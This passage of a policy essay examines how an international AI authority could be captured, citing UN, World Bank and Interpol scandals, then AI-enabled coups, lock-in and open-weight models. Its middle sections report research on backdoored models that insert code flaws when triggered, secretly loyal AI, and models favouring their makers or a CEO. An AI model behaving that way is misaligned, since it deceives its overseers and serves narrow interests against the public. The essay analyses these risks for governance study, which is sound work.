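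Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the aid changed any votes, since nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. Governments also tend to put a resolution to the vote only once they know it will pass. The United States punished at least one country for its vote, cutting aid to Yemen after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, uses votes that members cast between 1960 and 2015 to test whether the United States pays openly when American voters like the recipient, and through loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when they don't. If so, an international body would be useful to a powerful member partly because it hides who is paying.

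Money also seems to help states get elected. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win a seat. An elected council can therefore include rich states that used aid to win their seats, as well as poor states that profit from membership.

### Bribery inside a programme

From 1996 to 2003 the UN let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil if the money went into a UN-controlled account and was spent mainly on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, later found that Saddam Hussein's government had used that freedom to raise $1.8 billion in illicit income.

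The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) explains that most of Iraq's illicit income from the programme came from kickbacks. From mid-2000 Iraq generally demanded 10 per cent from every supplier and called it an "after-sales-service" fee. A company with $1 million of goods to sell could write a contract for $1.1 million, secretly pay Iraq $100,000 and recover the full price from the UN's account, so money meant for food went to the regime. These fees brought in $1.02 billion, and inflated charges for transport inside Iraq another $530 million. Oil buyers also paid surcharges of 10 to 30 cents a barrel, $229 million in all, into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies.

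The Committee linked illicit payments to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers and 139 oil buyers. It cautioned that a company it named might not have known about the payments, because an agent might have made them. But paying was common, and some companies defended it as a normal cost of doing business with Iraq.

The programme's own officials took far smaller sums. Benon Sevan, who ran it for the UN, asked Iraq to allocate oil to a small trading company, which bought 7.3 million barrels and made a profit of about $1.5 million. The company passed $579,669 to a Geneva account controlled by a close friend of Sevan's. The friend withdrew cash when one or both men were in Geneva, and soon afterwards Sevan and his wife deposited cash in New York, $147,184 in total. Sevan had declared $160,000 in cash from an aunt, but investigators doubted she could have afforded it. The Independent Inquiry Committee's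 *Third Interim Report* (2005) concluded that he had corruptly benefited, based on a "reasonable sufficiency" of evidence, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It also found that a UN procurement officer, Alexander Yakovlev, had received more than $950,000 from UN contractors in an offshore account. He pleaded guilty in New York the day the report was published.

Sevan and Yakovlev together received less than a thousandth of what Iraq collected. Stricter vetting of UN staff would have caught both men but left nearly all the fraud in place, because the rules let the sanctioned government choose who profited.

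Iraq also tried to buy policy. It favoured companies from countries it considered friendly, especially permanent members of the Security Council that might ease the sanctions, and Russian companies got almost a third of the oil. Early on, it also gave oil to American companies in the hope of softening American policy, but when that didn't work, it gave that oil to the Russians too. Volcker thought "the politicization of the process" stood out, according to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ*. UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005) reported that he blamed the member states and the Council as well as the UN's own staff. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a CIA estimate that Iraq earned $10.9 billion by smuggling oil outside the programme, about six times what it made from kickbacks and surcharges.

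Some of the outsiders who served as checks had conflicts of interest too. The French bank BNP held the UN's account and also financed many of the oil buyers, who wanted confidentiality. It was unusually well placed to notice the surcharges but failed to investigate them. Two trading companies bribed an inspector at an Iraqi port to let a tanker take on extra oil, and did it twice before the ship's captain alerted the authorities.

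### Pressure on the people who produce the numbers

An international body can also go wrong without anyone taking money. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy they made it to do business, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2021 the Bank hired outside lawyers to find out why some of the data were wrong. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

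The World Bank ranked China 78th in its 2018 Doing Business report, the same place as the year before. China should have ranked 85th, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. At the time, the Bank was asking its member states for more capital, and China was unhappy about its ranking. Senior Chinese officials contacted the Bank's leaders increasingly often in the month before publication, the Daily Monitor reported from the lawyers' findings. Staff first looked for a method that would produce a better result. Verdict describes attempts to add data from Hong Kong and Macau or to score China on its best-performing city alone. When these failed, staff changed three of China's indicators: starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes.

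The lawyers alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and later head of the IMF, had become directly involved. She disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her job. Whoever gave the instructions, the managers believed the Bank would be in serious trouble if it didn't get the money, a motive many decent people would share. An AI inspectorate that depended on Washington or Beijing for its next budget would have the same motive to find a reason to pass one of their models.

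The World Bank did correct itself. Employees complained of "undue pressure", auditors recalculated the Doing Business rankings, and the Bank dropped the report in 2021. But outsiders could read the published method, and staff could compare the old figures with the new. An AI agency that kept its test results secret would lose much of that protection.

### Members who turn a body on their critics

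Interpol passes requests between the police forces of its 196 member countries. A red notice asks police to find a person and arrest them provisionally while the requesting country seeks extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but it publishes more than ten thousand red notices a year and depends on the requesting government for most of its information about each one.

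Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, while he was on his honeymoon in November 2018. They acted on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested, although Interpol's policy bars notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. A Bahraini court had sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for vandalising a police station. He denied it, saying he had been playing in a televised match at the time. He had also publicly criticised a member of Bahrain's ruling family. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

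Interpol has refused some requests of this kind, including Russia's repeated attempts to have member states pursue Bill Browder, a financier who campaigns against the Russian government. It now has a specialist team that screens requests. Even so, Bahrain got a critic arrested by submitting a form that looked routine, without bribing anyone or winning a majority. The MIRI draft would leave an AI authority open to similar abuse, because it bans certain research and has officials monitor the people who used to do it. A government could accuse a dissident programmer of forbidden work, and foreign inspectors might find the accusation hard to disprove without seizing his computer.

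### Funders and borrowed experts

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows how donors can openly steer an international body. In 2020 and 2021, compulsory dues covered about a sixth of its budget. Governments and foundations gave the rest voluntarily and mostly decided what it was for. Polio eradication, which large donors favoured, took about a fifth of the 2018–19 budget. Few people would call this corrupt, and polio is a good cause, but it meant that member states voting in the assembly did not fully control WHO's priorities. In 2022, member states agreed to raise the dues in stages until they cover half of the core budget. The United States, the largest funder, left in January 2026, by which time WHO had already cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth.

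Experts who advise an international body can also depend on money from industry. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ in 2010 that three scientists who helped to write WHO's 2004 guidance on influenza drugs had taken money from companies that made them. WHO had not published those interests. An independent review in 2011 criticised the secrecy but found no evidence of wrongdoing in how WHO had handled the 2009 pandemic. That verdict seems fair on the known facts, but nobody outside WHO could have reached it at the time, because WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret.

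A weapons inspectorate that borrows staff from governments also risks being used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and went on paying them. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to listen in on Iraqi communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, often to obstruct them, and the reports gave that accusation some support. The inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue.

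### Capture by industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, this can happen without bribes. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers a dollar a year and earns ten companies $10 million each. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, while each company can afford lobbyists, lawyers and donations to both parties, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

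Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over who can enter the market, action against substitutes for its products, and fixed prices. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new airline onto the main national routes since its creation in 1938. In 1978 Congress took away the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the big airlines objected. So capture can end if a legislature has power over the regulator and enough voters start to care.

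Regulators may also depend on the industry for information or hope to work there later. An AI regulator would be particularly exposed to this, because the companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge needed to test them.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Long adds that it would support independent evaluators working inside each developer, and that the companies still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.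 As of late October 2026 they had not launched it, and nobody had explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the current plan has no government supervisor. FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reject its rules, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

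In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in public price data that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they examined. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured the self-regulator and forced it to reform. Outsiders would not have public data of that quality to check the AI body, and no regulator like the SEC would oversee it.

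The idea quickly drew objections. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He and Jensen Huang of Nvidia see the kind of AI regulation the leading laboratories favour as capture by incumbents. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the laboratories' plans "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and, at the same time, an exemption from competition law.

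Three of the four benefits that Stigler said industries seek from regulation fit the charge. A $10 million round of tests would add 1 per cent to a $1 billion development budget but 20 per cent to a $50 million one, so a uniform standard hurts small entrants most. Open-weight models are the main substitute for the founders' paid services, and a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude them. Agreeing to slow down together would also limit supply, much as a price-fixing ring does, and some legal experts think a coordinated pause could break antitrust law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the government to enable such cooperation through a standards body or waivers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, does not expect to need a waiver and points out that airlines already share sensitive safety information.

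The objectors have interests too. Meta competes with all three founders and would have to follow standards its rivals wrote or explain publicly why it wouldn't. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from having many developers training as much as they can. Any test would cost Cohere relatively more. The objectors could still be right about barriers to entry, but Nvidia might also oppose a rule that slowed only the largest laboratories and did nothing to shut out newcomers.

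Their argument is also stronger against a body with legal power than against the one now planned. In Stigler's account, companies profit from regulation because the state forces everyone else to obey it. A voluntary body cannot keep Cohere out of the market, and for now it seems more likely to be too lenient with its own members than to harm anyone else. That would change if governments or large customers began to insist on its certificate. Other companies would then have to adopt the three founders' practices to compete, and whoever wrote the first standards would have a head start that is hard to take away. One way to avoid this is to bind only the leaders, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, which would require audits from the top laboratories alone.

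### When inspectors resisted

The International Atomic Energy Agency failed badly in Iraq and then improved. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Iraq was meanwhile working on a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The failure can be explained without bribery or pressure, because the agency was doing what its member states had mandated, which was to count declared material. Inspectors found the secret programme only after Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given them the right to go almost anywhere.

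The agency's board then confirmed that the agency could demand to inspect undeclared sites. Inspectors began to take dust samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment, and to use satellite pictures and intelligence from member states. The stricter approach soon exposed cheating by North Korea, though the agency could not stop it. In 1992 samples from there did not match what the government had said about its plutonium, and when North Korea refused further access, the agency reported it to the Security Council. A new agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

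In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency publicly contradicted its most powerful member, the United States, which was arguing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. He reported that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forged, and that the aluminium tubes the US government had linked to enrichment were probably not for that purpose. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. American investigators afterwards concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The US government later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but he was reappointed in 2005.

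Another inspectorate fared very differently a year before the war. José Bustani headed the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and called a special vote. In April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he had long since been replaced. The two cases involved the same powerful member and much the same dispute but ended differently, so it would be rash to generalise about whether international inspectors can resist a great power. ElBaradei could point to physical measurements and to letters that had been forged, and enough governments were willing to keep him, whereas most of Bustani's defenders abstained.

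Somebody discovered every one of these cases, so they are a biased sample that leaves out any international body that hid its capture well.

### What would change in an AI authority

A council made up only of the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, has no poor members whose votes are for sale. The obvious danger is that the two privately agree to ignore each other's violations. The 15-member council is more exposed to vote buying than the Security Council because it has no veto. The political scientist Barry O'Neill, whom Kuziemko and Werker cite, used a standard index of voting power to estimate that each temporary member of the Security Council holds less than 0.2 per cent of the power, since the vetoes decide nearly everything. With 15 equal votes, each member would hold 6.7 per cent, more than thirty times as much.

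A permanent member that wanted to block an inspection would need seven other governments to vote no or abstain. At the busy-year rate of $45 million each, their votes would cost $315 million a year, or perhaps twice as much in today's money. Belfield estimates that a single frontier training run in 2030 will cost hundreds of billions. Governments would surely charge more for a vote on superintelligence than for one on sanctions, but the permanent member could still afford a hundred times the price.

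Small-scale bribery should be harder in an agency that inspects five to ten large companies than in a programme with thousands of contractors. But each bribe would be worth far more, and an official who could approve a forbidden training run, or delay a competitor's by six months, might ask for many times Sevan's $147,184. If inspectors from two rival countries both have to sign, as MIRI proposes for training runs, a briber has to corrupt both of them.

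How easily an authority can be pressured depends largely on what its inspectors measure. They can count chips and measure electricity, and whoever signs a false figure takes a risk. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgment, and a manager who wants a particular answer can try one test after another, as the World Bank's staff did with China's data. An authority that limits compute is therefore less open to this kind of pressure than one that licenses models by capability, though it must still use judgment whenever it grants an exemption.

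Staffing would be a weakness under any design. The authority would have to hire from the laboratories it inspects or borrow staff from the governments that fund it, and staff from a laboratory might own shares in it. Inspectors would see training code that would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. After UNSCOM, China and the United States would have good reason to suspect each other's inspectors.

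Secrecy makes all of this harder to discover. Volcker's investigators had the records of Iraqi ministries because the government that took the kickbacks had fallen. Nobody is likely to get the internal files of the American or Chinese government that way. Christie and Schultz had public prices, and the World Bank's critics had a published method. An AI authority would have good reasons to keep model weights, security flaws and the details of dangerous abilities secret, and a corrupt official could use the same secrecy rules to hide misconduct.

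## How control of the strongest AI could become unaccountable rule

An ordinary corrupt agency depends on other people. The World Bank needed its members' money, and Benon Sevan needed a trading company and a friend with a Geneva bank account. Members can stop paying such an agency, and investigators can question its staff. Critics of a central AI authority think it could be much worse, because whoever commanded AI far stronger than everyone else's might no longer need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse them.

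### What disappears when projects merge

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the US government merged the leading American projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or closed all but one. AGI is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person. The paper is a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

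A merger would remove rivals who can understand what a developer has done and have a commercial reason to expose it. Suppose a company quietly trained its model to favour its founder in business disputes. Today, researchers at another company could test the model, publish what they found and win over some of the customers, but after a merger they would work for the same founder.

Outsiders would also get worse AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their newest models soon and fairly cheaply, so hospitals, newspapers and small firms are never very far behind the developers. A single project could keep its best model for internal use without losing customers. Forethought expects this to weaken everyone else considerably, because by then what people can do in general might depend largely on their access to AI.

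The project and the government would also grow closer. The president has limited time, so a single project would get more of his attention than each of five would. The project could draw on the state's money and legal powers, and the government would have less reason to police a project it had come to regard as its own.

Rules could restore some of what the merger took away. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold as well as competition does. A company that stops selling good products loses its customers, but a project with no competitor can break a rule without consequence unless somebody is strong enough to enforce it.

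Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would end the race between American companies and might better protect model weights from theft. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights, and regulation might ease the companies' race without a merger. Any of these predictions could be wrong, because good regulation is hard to write, the US government may be unable to secure several projects at once, and China may not have enough chips to speed up.

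Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger cuts this risk by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by only two points, so the total risk rises. If it starts at 50 per cent, the merger lowers it by ten points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Two people who agree on how a merger would affect power could therefore still disagree about whether to merge.

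All this concerns an American project. A global one would be safer in one respect, since several governments would share control and no president could treat it as part of his own administration. But it would be more dangerous in another, because a project that included China would have no serious competitor left. A merged American project would still have a Chinese competitor, whose engineers could test the American project's products and whose army its leaders would have to reckon with.

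### Ruling without other people's cooperation

A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of people to go along with him. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up within a week. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

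Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of government would no longer have to persuade anyone to carry out his orders if advanced AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, and all obeyed him. This could come about legally and in the open. A government might automate one department to save money and the next because the first went well, without deciding whether the systems should obey an illegal order from the president. A clerk who gets such an order can resign or call a journalist, but an AI system will refuse only if somebody has built it to do so.

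Current models seem to favour whoever they report to. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers tested eight frontier models on an investment decision and varied only the two sentences in the instructions that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. They concluded that models act to serve a chief executive's personal incentives, even at the organisation's expense. An investment decision is very different from an order to fire on a crowd, so this is weak evidence about coups. But it suggests that a government could end up with AI officials loyal to one person without intending to.

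Rulers also need money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Once AI does the work, that reason disappears. They compare such a state to one funded by oil. Governments funded by natural resources need their people less, and many of these countries are poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

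Oil states treat their people very differently, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose figures Drago and Laine use, attribute much of the difference to fear of revolt, which led most Gulf rulers to buy their subjects off with a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this pressure would work on a government with advanced AI, which could spot a rebellion early and defeat it with cheap drones.

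Norway avoided the resource curse without any threat of revolt. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for every inhabitant. Scholars dispute how general the curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no overall tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect does appear from about 1980, after governments had taken over the foreign companies that used to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the harm to democracy depends heavily on whether rulers collect the income directly, as they could from a state-owned AI project.

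An international authority has no taxpayers, so it depends on its member states for money. If it sold the services of the world's strongest AI, it could fund itself, and its members would lose their simplest means of disciplining it. Members sometimes misuse their control over funding, as the United States arguably did when it forced José Bustani out of the chemical weapons inspectorate. But without that control, they would have little to threaten the authority with except force, and it might be better armed than they were.

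### Loyalties that nobody can see

Legislators can at least object if an AI system openly obeys the president, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. A few engineers with access to training could teach a model to behave well in every test but serve their employer when triggered by a particular date or phrase, for example. If an army used that model to run its drones, the employer could take command of them. Controlling a small part of the army might be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded while the rest stood aside. Developers also use AI to help train newer AI, so a secretly loyal model could pass that loyalty on to its successors after the engineers who planted it had left.

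Researchers have already built simple hidden triggers into AI models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. In a related experiment, training a model against examples of its bad behaviour sometimes only made the trigger more precise, so testers were less likely to set it off by accident.

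Auditors have some chance of finding a model's hidden goal if they get enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's concealed objective. Three succeeded. The fourth could use the model only as a customer would, without its weights or training data, and failed. One experiment with four teams doesn't prove much, but it suggests why the loss of expert rivals worries Forethought. A single project could decide which outsiders, if any, got the kind of access the successful teams had.

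Some commercial models already favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) took 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 forms of question. They compared how favourably each company's models treated their own maker and the others. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 would mean that a model always excused its maker and always condemned everybody else. The models from Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.15. The researchers found strong evidence of bias for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and no evidence of it for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

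Finke and Casper don't know whether any company intended this, and a tendency to play down bad news is much milder than a secret loyalty. But an ordinary user could not have noticed the tendency in conversation, and it took a large statistical comparison to establish. They also describe a cruder case, in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's written instructions, directed against sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Anyone who can get a model to repeat its instructions can find a change like that, but this method won't reveal the same preference if a developer trains it into the weights.

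A joint project might be better than a national one at finding hidden triggers, because American and Chinese engineers working on the same model would have strong reason to search for each other's. But both would need to see the training data and the weights, and each government would worry about what the other might do with a copy.

### Capabilities that only a few people can use

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe the danger that the heads of a project, or the officials above them, might have access to abilities nobody else has. This danger requires neither a robot army nor a hidden trigger. They could set thousands of copies of their best model to find flaws in other states' networks, design weapons or plan a political campaign, while the public still used last year's version. People outside the project might never find out. If the model also did most of the project's research,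 the project's lead could grow every month, and a company that began with an ordinary commercial advantage could become impossible to catch.

An authority that builds AI could combine all these opportunities. The director would command systems that do the staff's work, the engineers would control the training of the only frontier model, and the governing council would decide who else could use it. Today, the head of an AI company has to worry about competitors, regulators and employees who might leave for another laboratory. The director of a successful world project would have no competing laboratory and might no longer need employees.

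Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the case for expecting one depends on reasoning and small experiments. It also assumes that the AI reliably obeys somebody. If developers can't control their systems, the plotters will lose control along with everyone else. People who think such a loss of control is likely have less reason to fear the director and more reason to fear the project itself.

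### Why such rule might last

In his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain why earlier tyrannies ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not want to keep up the same terror. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find faithful successors, which is difficult while freer countries exist. Its future leaders have to learn about the outside world or the country falls behind, but what they learn tends to destroy their faith.

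A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no richer neighbour to make its officials doubt it. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was "movement in the direction of world government". On Econlib (2008) he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In the essay he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He admitted that these figures were guesses, and nobody can test them. But the 250-fold difference between the last two indicates how much his estimate depends on the world having more than one independent country.

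Caplan wrote before modern AI, which might solve a ruler's succession problem. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime could entrust its aims to AI systems, store many copies of them, and compare the copies regularly to correct any change. Unlike a human successor, such a system would not die or abandon the regime's aims after a visit abroad. If it also ran the police and the army, a founder's wishes could remain in force long after everyone who shared them was dead. This extreme form of lock-in would need AI that keeps its goals unchanged for centuries, which nobody knows how to build.

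An AI authority would leave countries in existence, so it is not a world government in Caplan's sense, but it is the kind of step he warned about. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he feared that dangers such as climate change or engineered diseases would encourage states to form unions that favour surveillance. He saw fascism and communism as movements that claimed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert.

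The comparison is a fair warning but a poor argument against any particular treaty, because some grave dangers are real. Democracies have taken emergency powers and given them up again, though often late. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure, and police were still demanding them in 1950, when the motorist Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the practice, and a new government abolished the cards in 1952. Britain still had independent courts and elections. An authority over AI would need similar checks in place before an emergency.

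In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave a neutral name to the arrangement Caplan feared. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, one dominant AI, or even a set of worldwide norms strong enough to enforce themselves. It could let nearly everything be decided locally and act only to stop wars and dangerous technology.

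A singleton could prevent an AI race because it would have no rivals, but nobody outside could correct it if it went wrong. A democratic singleton would therefore need a constitution that is impossible to overthrow and leaders who are easy to remove, which is difficult to achieve. National democracies manage this fairly well, but a president who refuses to leave office can expect other countries to cut off trade or shelter his opponents, and a singleton's leaders would face no such pressure. 80,000 Hours considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than long-lasting totalitarianism, but thinks even the latter would cause enough suffering to be worth great effort to avoid.

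### What a body that only forbids could do

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their treaty invites authoritarian rule by describing who would hold power without it. They expect that, unless governments intervene, a private company, perhaps with help from government agencies, will build superintelligence under very little public oversight. If the company kept the system obedient, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in existence. Without superintelligence, no one would have that power, and governments would have time to decide how to share it.

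The range of one to ten is a rough guess, and it applies only if one developer gets far ahead. If several stay close, more people will have some share of the power, though hardly the public. Forethought thinks governments could keep the leader from pulling far ahead, for example by making it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Scher and colleagues compare their treaty with an almost unregulated race, which makes the treaty look better than a comparison with several well-supervised projects would. They would answer that supervision doesn't help if nobody, including the supervisors, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

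An agency that forbids AI has much less power than one that builds it. Its head has inspectors and files, but no model that could replace an army and no research that the rest of the world lacks. The agency can't plant a secret loyalty in systems it doesn't train. It needs a large human staff who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and it has to ask its member states for money. Apart from surveillance and force, most of what critics fear from a central authority comes from owning the strongest AI, so their case against a joint project only partly applies to MIRI's treaty.

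The surveillance and force would still be considerable, since the authority would track chips and researchers, and its members could bomb a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that it controls exports, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think several countries could share control of the new powers, define them narrowly and make their use more transparent.

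The American precedents are less comforting than they seem. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times. Staff had searched for people arrested at protests, and in one case for some 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress had authorised the collection to watch foreigners abroad. However, a court with access to secret records reviewed the searches, and the FBI tightened its rules. An AI authority's register of researchers would be much smaller, but it would list the people best able to tell the public if the authority was cheating.

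Selective enforcement could do even more harm. Suppose inspectors overlook one government's site with 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10^26, some 350 times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that everyone else still obeys. The government would then have exclusive access to a new generation of AI while the authority held back its rivals, an advantage no company can arrange in a competitive market.

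A site of that size would be hard to hide from the other great power's satellites, which is a strong reason to let each power verify independently. The treaty also leaves existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because a country that broke the agreement could start training quickly. But it also protects against a cheating member, because the others could resume training just as quickly. If states destroyed the chips, a single hidden cluster would be much more valuable to its owner, and the rest of the world would need years to respond.

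A halt to AI development would leave governments with the AI they already have. A police state could keep using existing models to sort through huge numbers of messages. The halt would keep such tools from improving much, which would protect people from the worst forms of automated rule, but it would not make any present government more answerable to its citizens.

A ban might concentrate the most power when it ends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Governments, which have armies and secrecy laws, would then replace companies in the race. If the agreement lasts and a joint project eventually replaces the ban, world leaders could first insist on a solution to the concentration of power. But the United States and China, as the council's members, would judge whether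 anyone had found one, and they would also be the most likely to run the project.

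## What open and locally run AI puts in people's hands

People who distrust every central arrangement already have a partial alternative, since anyone with a good laptop can download an open-weight model and use it without asking a company, a government or a treaty body. How much independence this gives them depends on where the model runs, because some of the benefits are lost on a rented server, even with open weights.

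### What a user gains, and where the model has to run

Privacy depends most on whose computer runs the model. When someone asks a commercial chatbot a question, the text goes to the provider's computers, where the provider can store it and the police can demand it. A model on the user's own computer can answer without sending the question anywhere. If the user runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the hosting company could read the text, as the AI company could have.

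Vitalik Buterin describes some partial remedies in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. Buterin thinks it greatly reduces leaks but warns that such hardware gets broken "all the time". Another is fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. He thinks it is still so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model remotely this way could also afford to run it at home.

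Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy either. If an assistant searches the web, its queries reveal to the search engine what its owner wants to know. Buterin keeps copies of Wikipedia and technical manuals on his own disk so that his model has to search less often.

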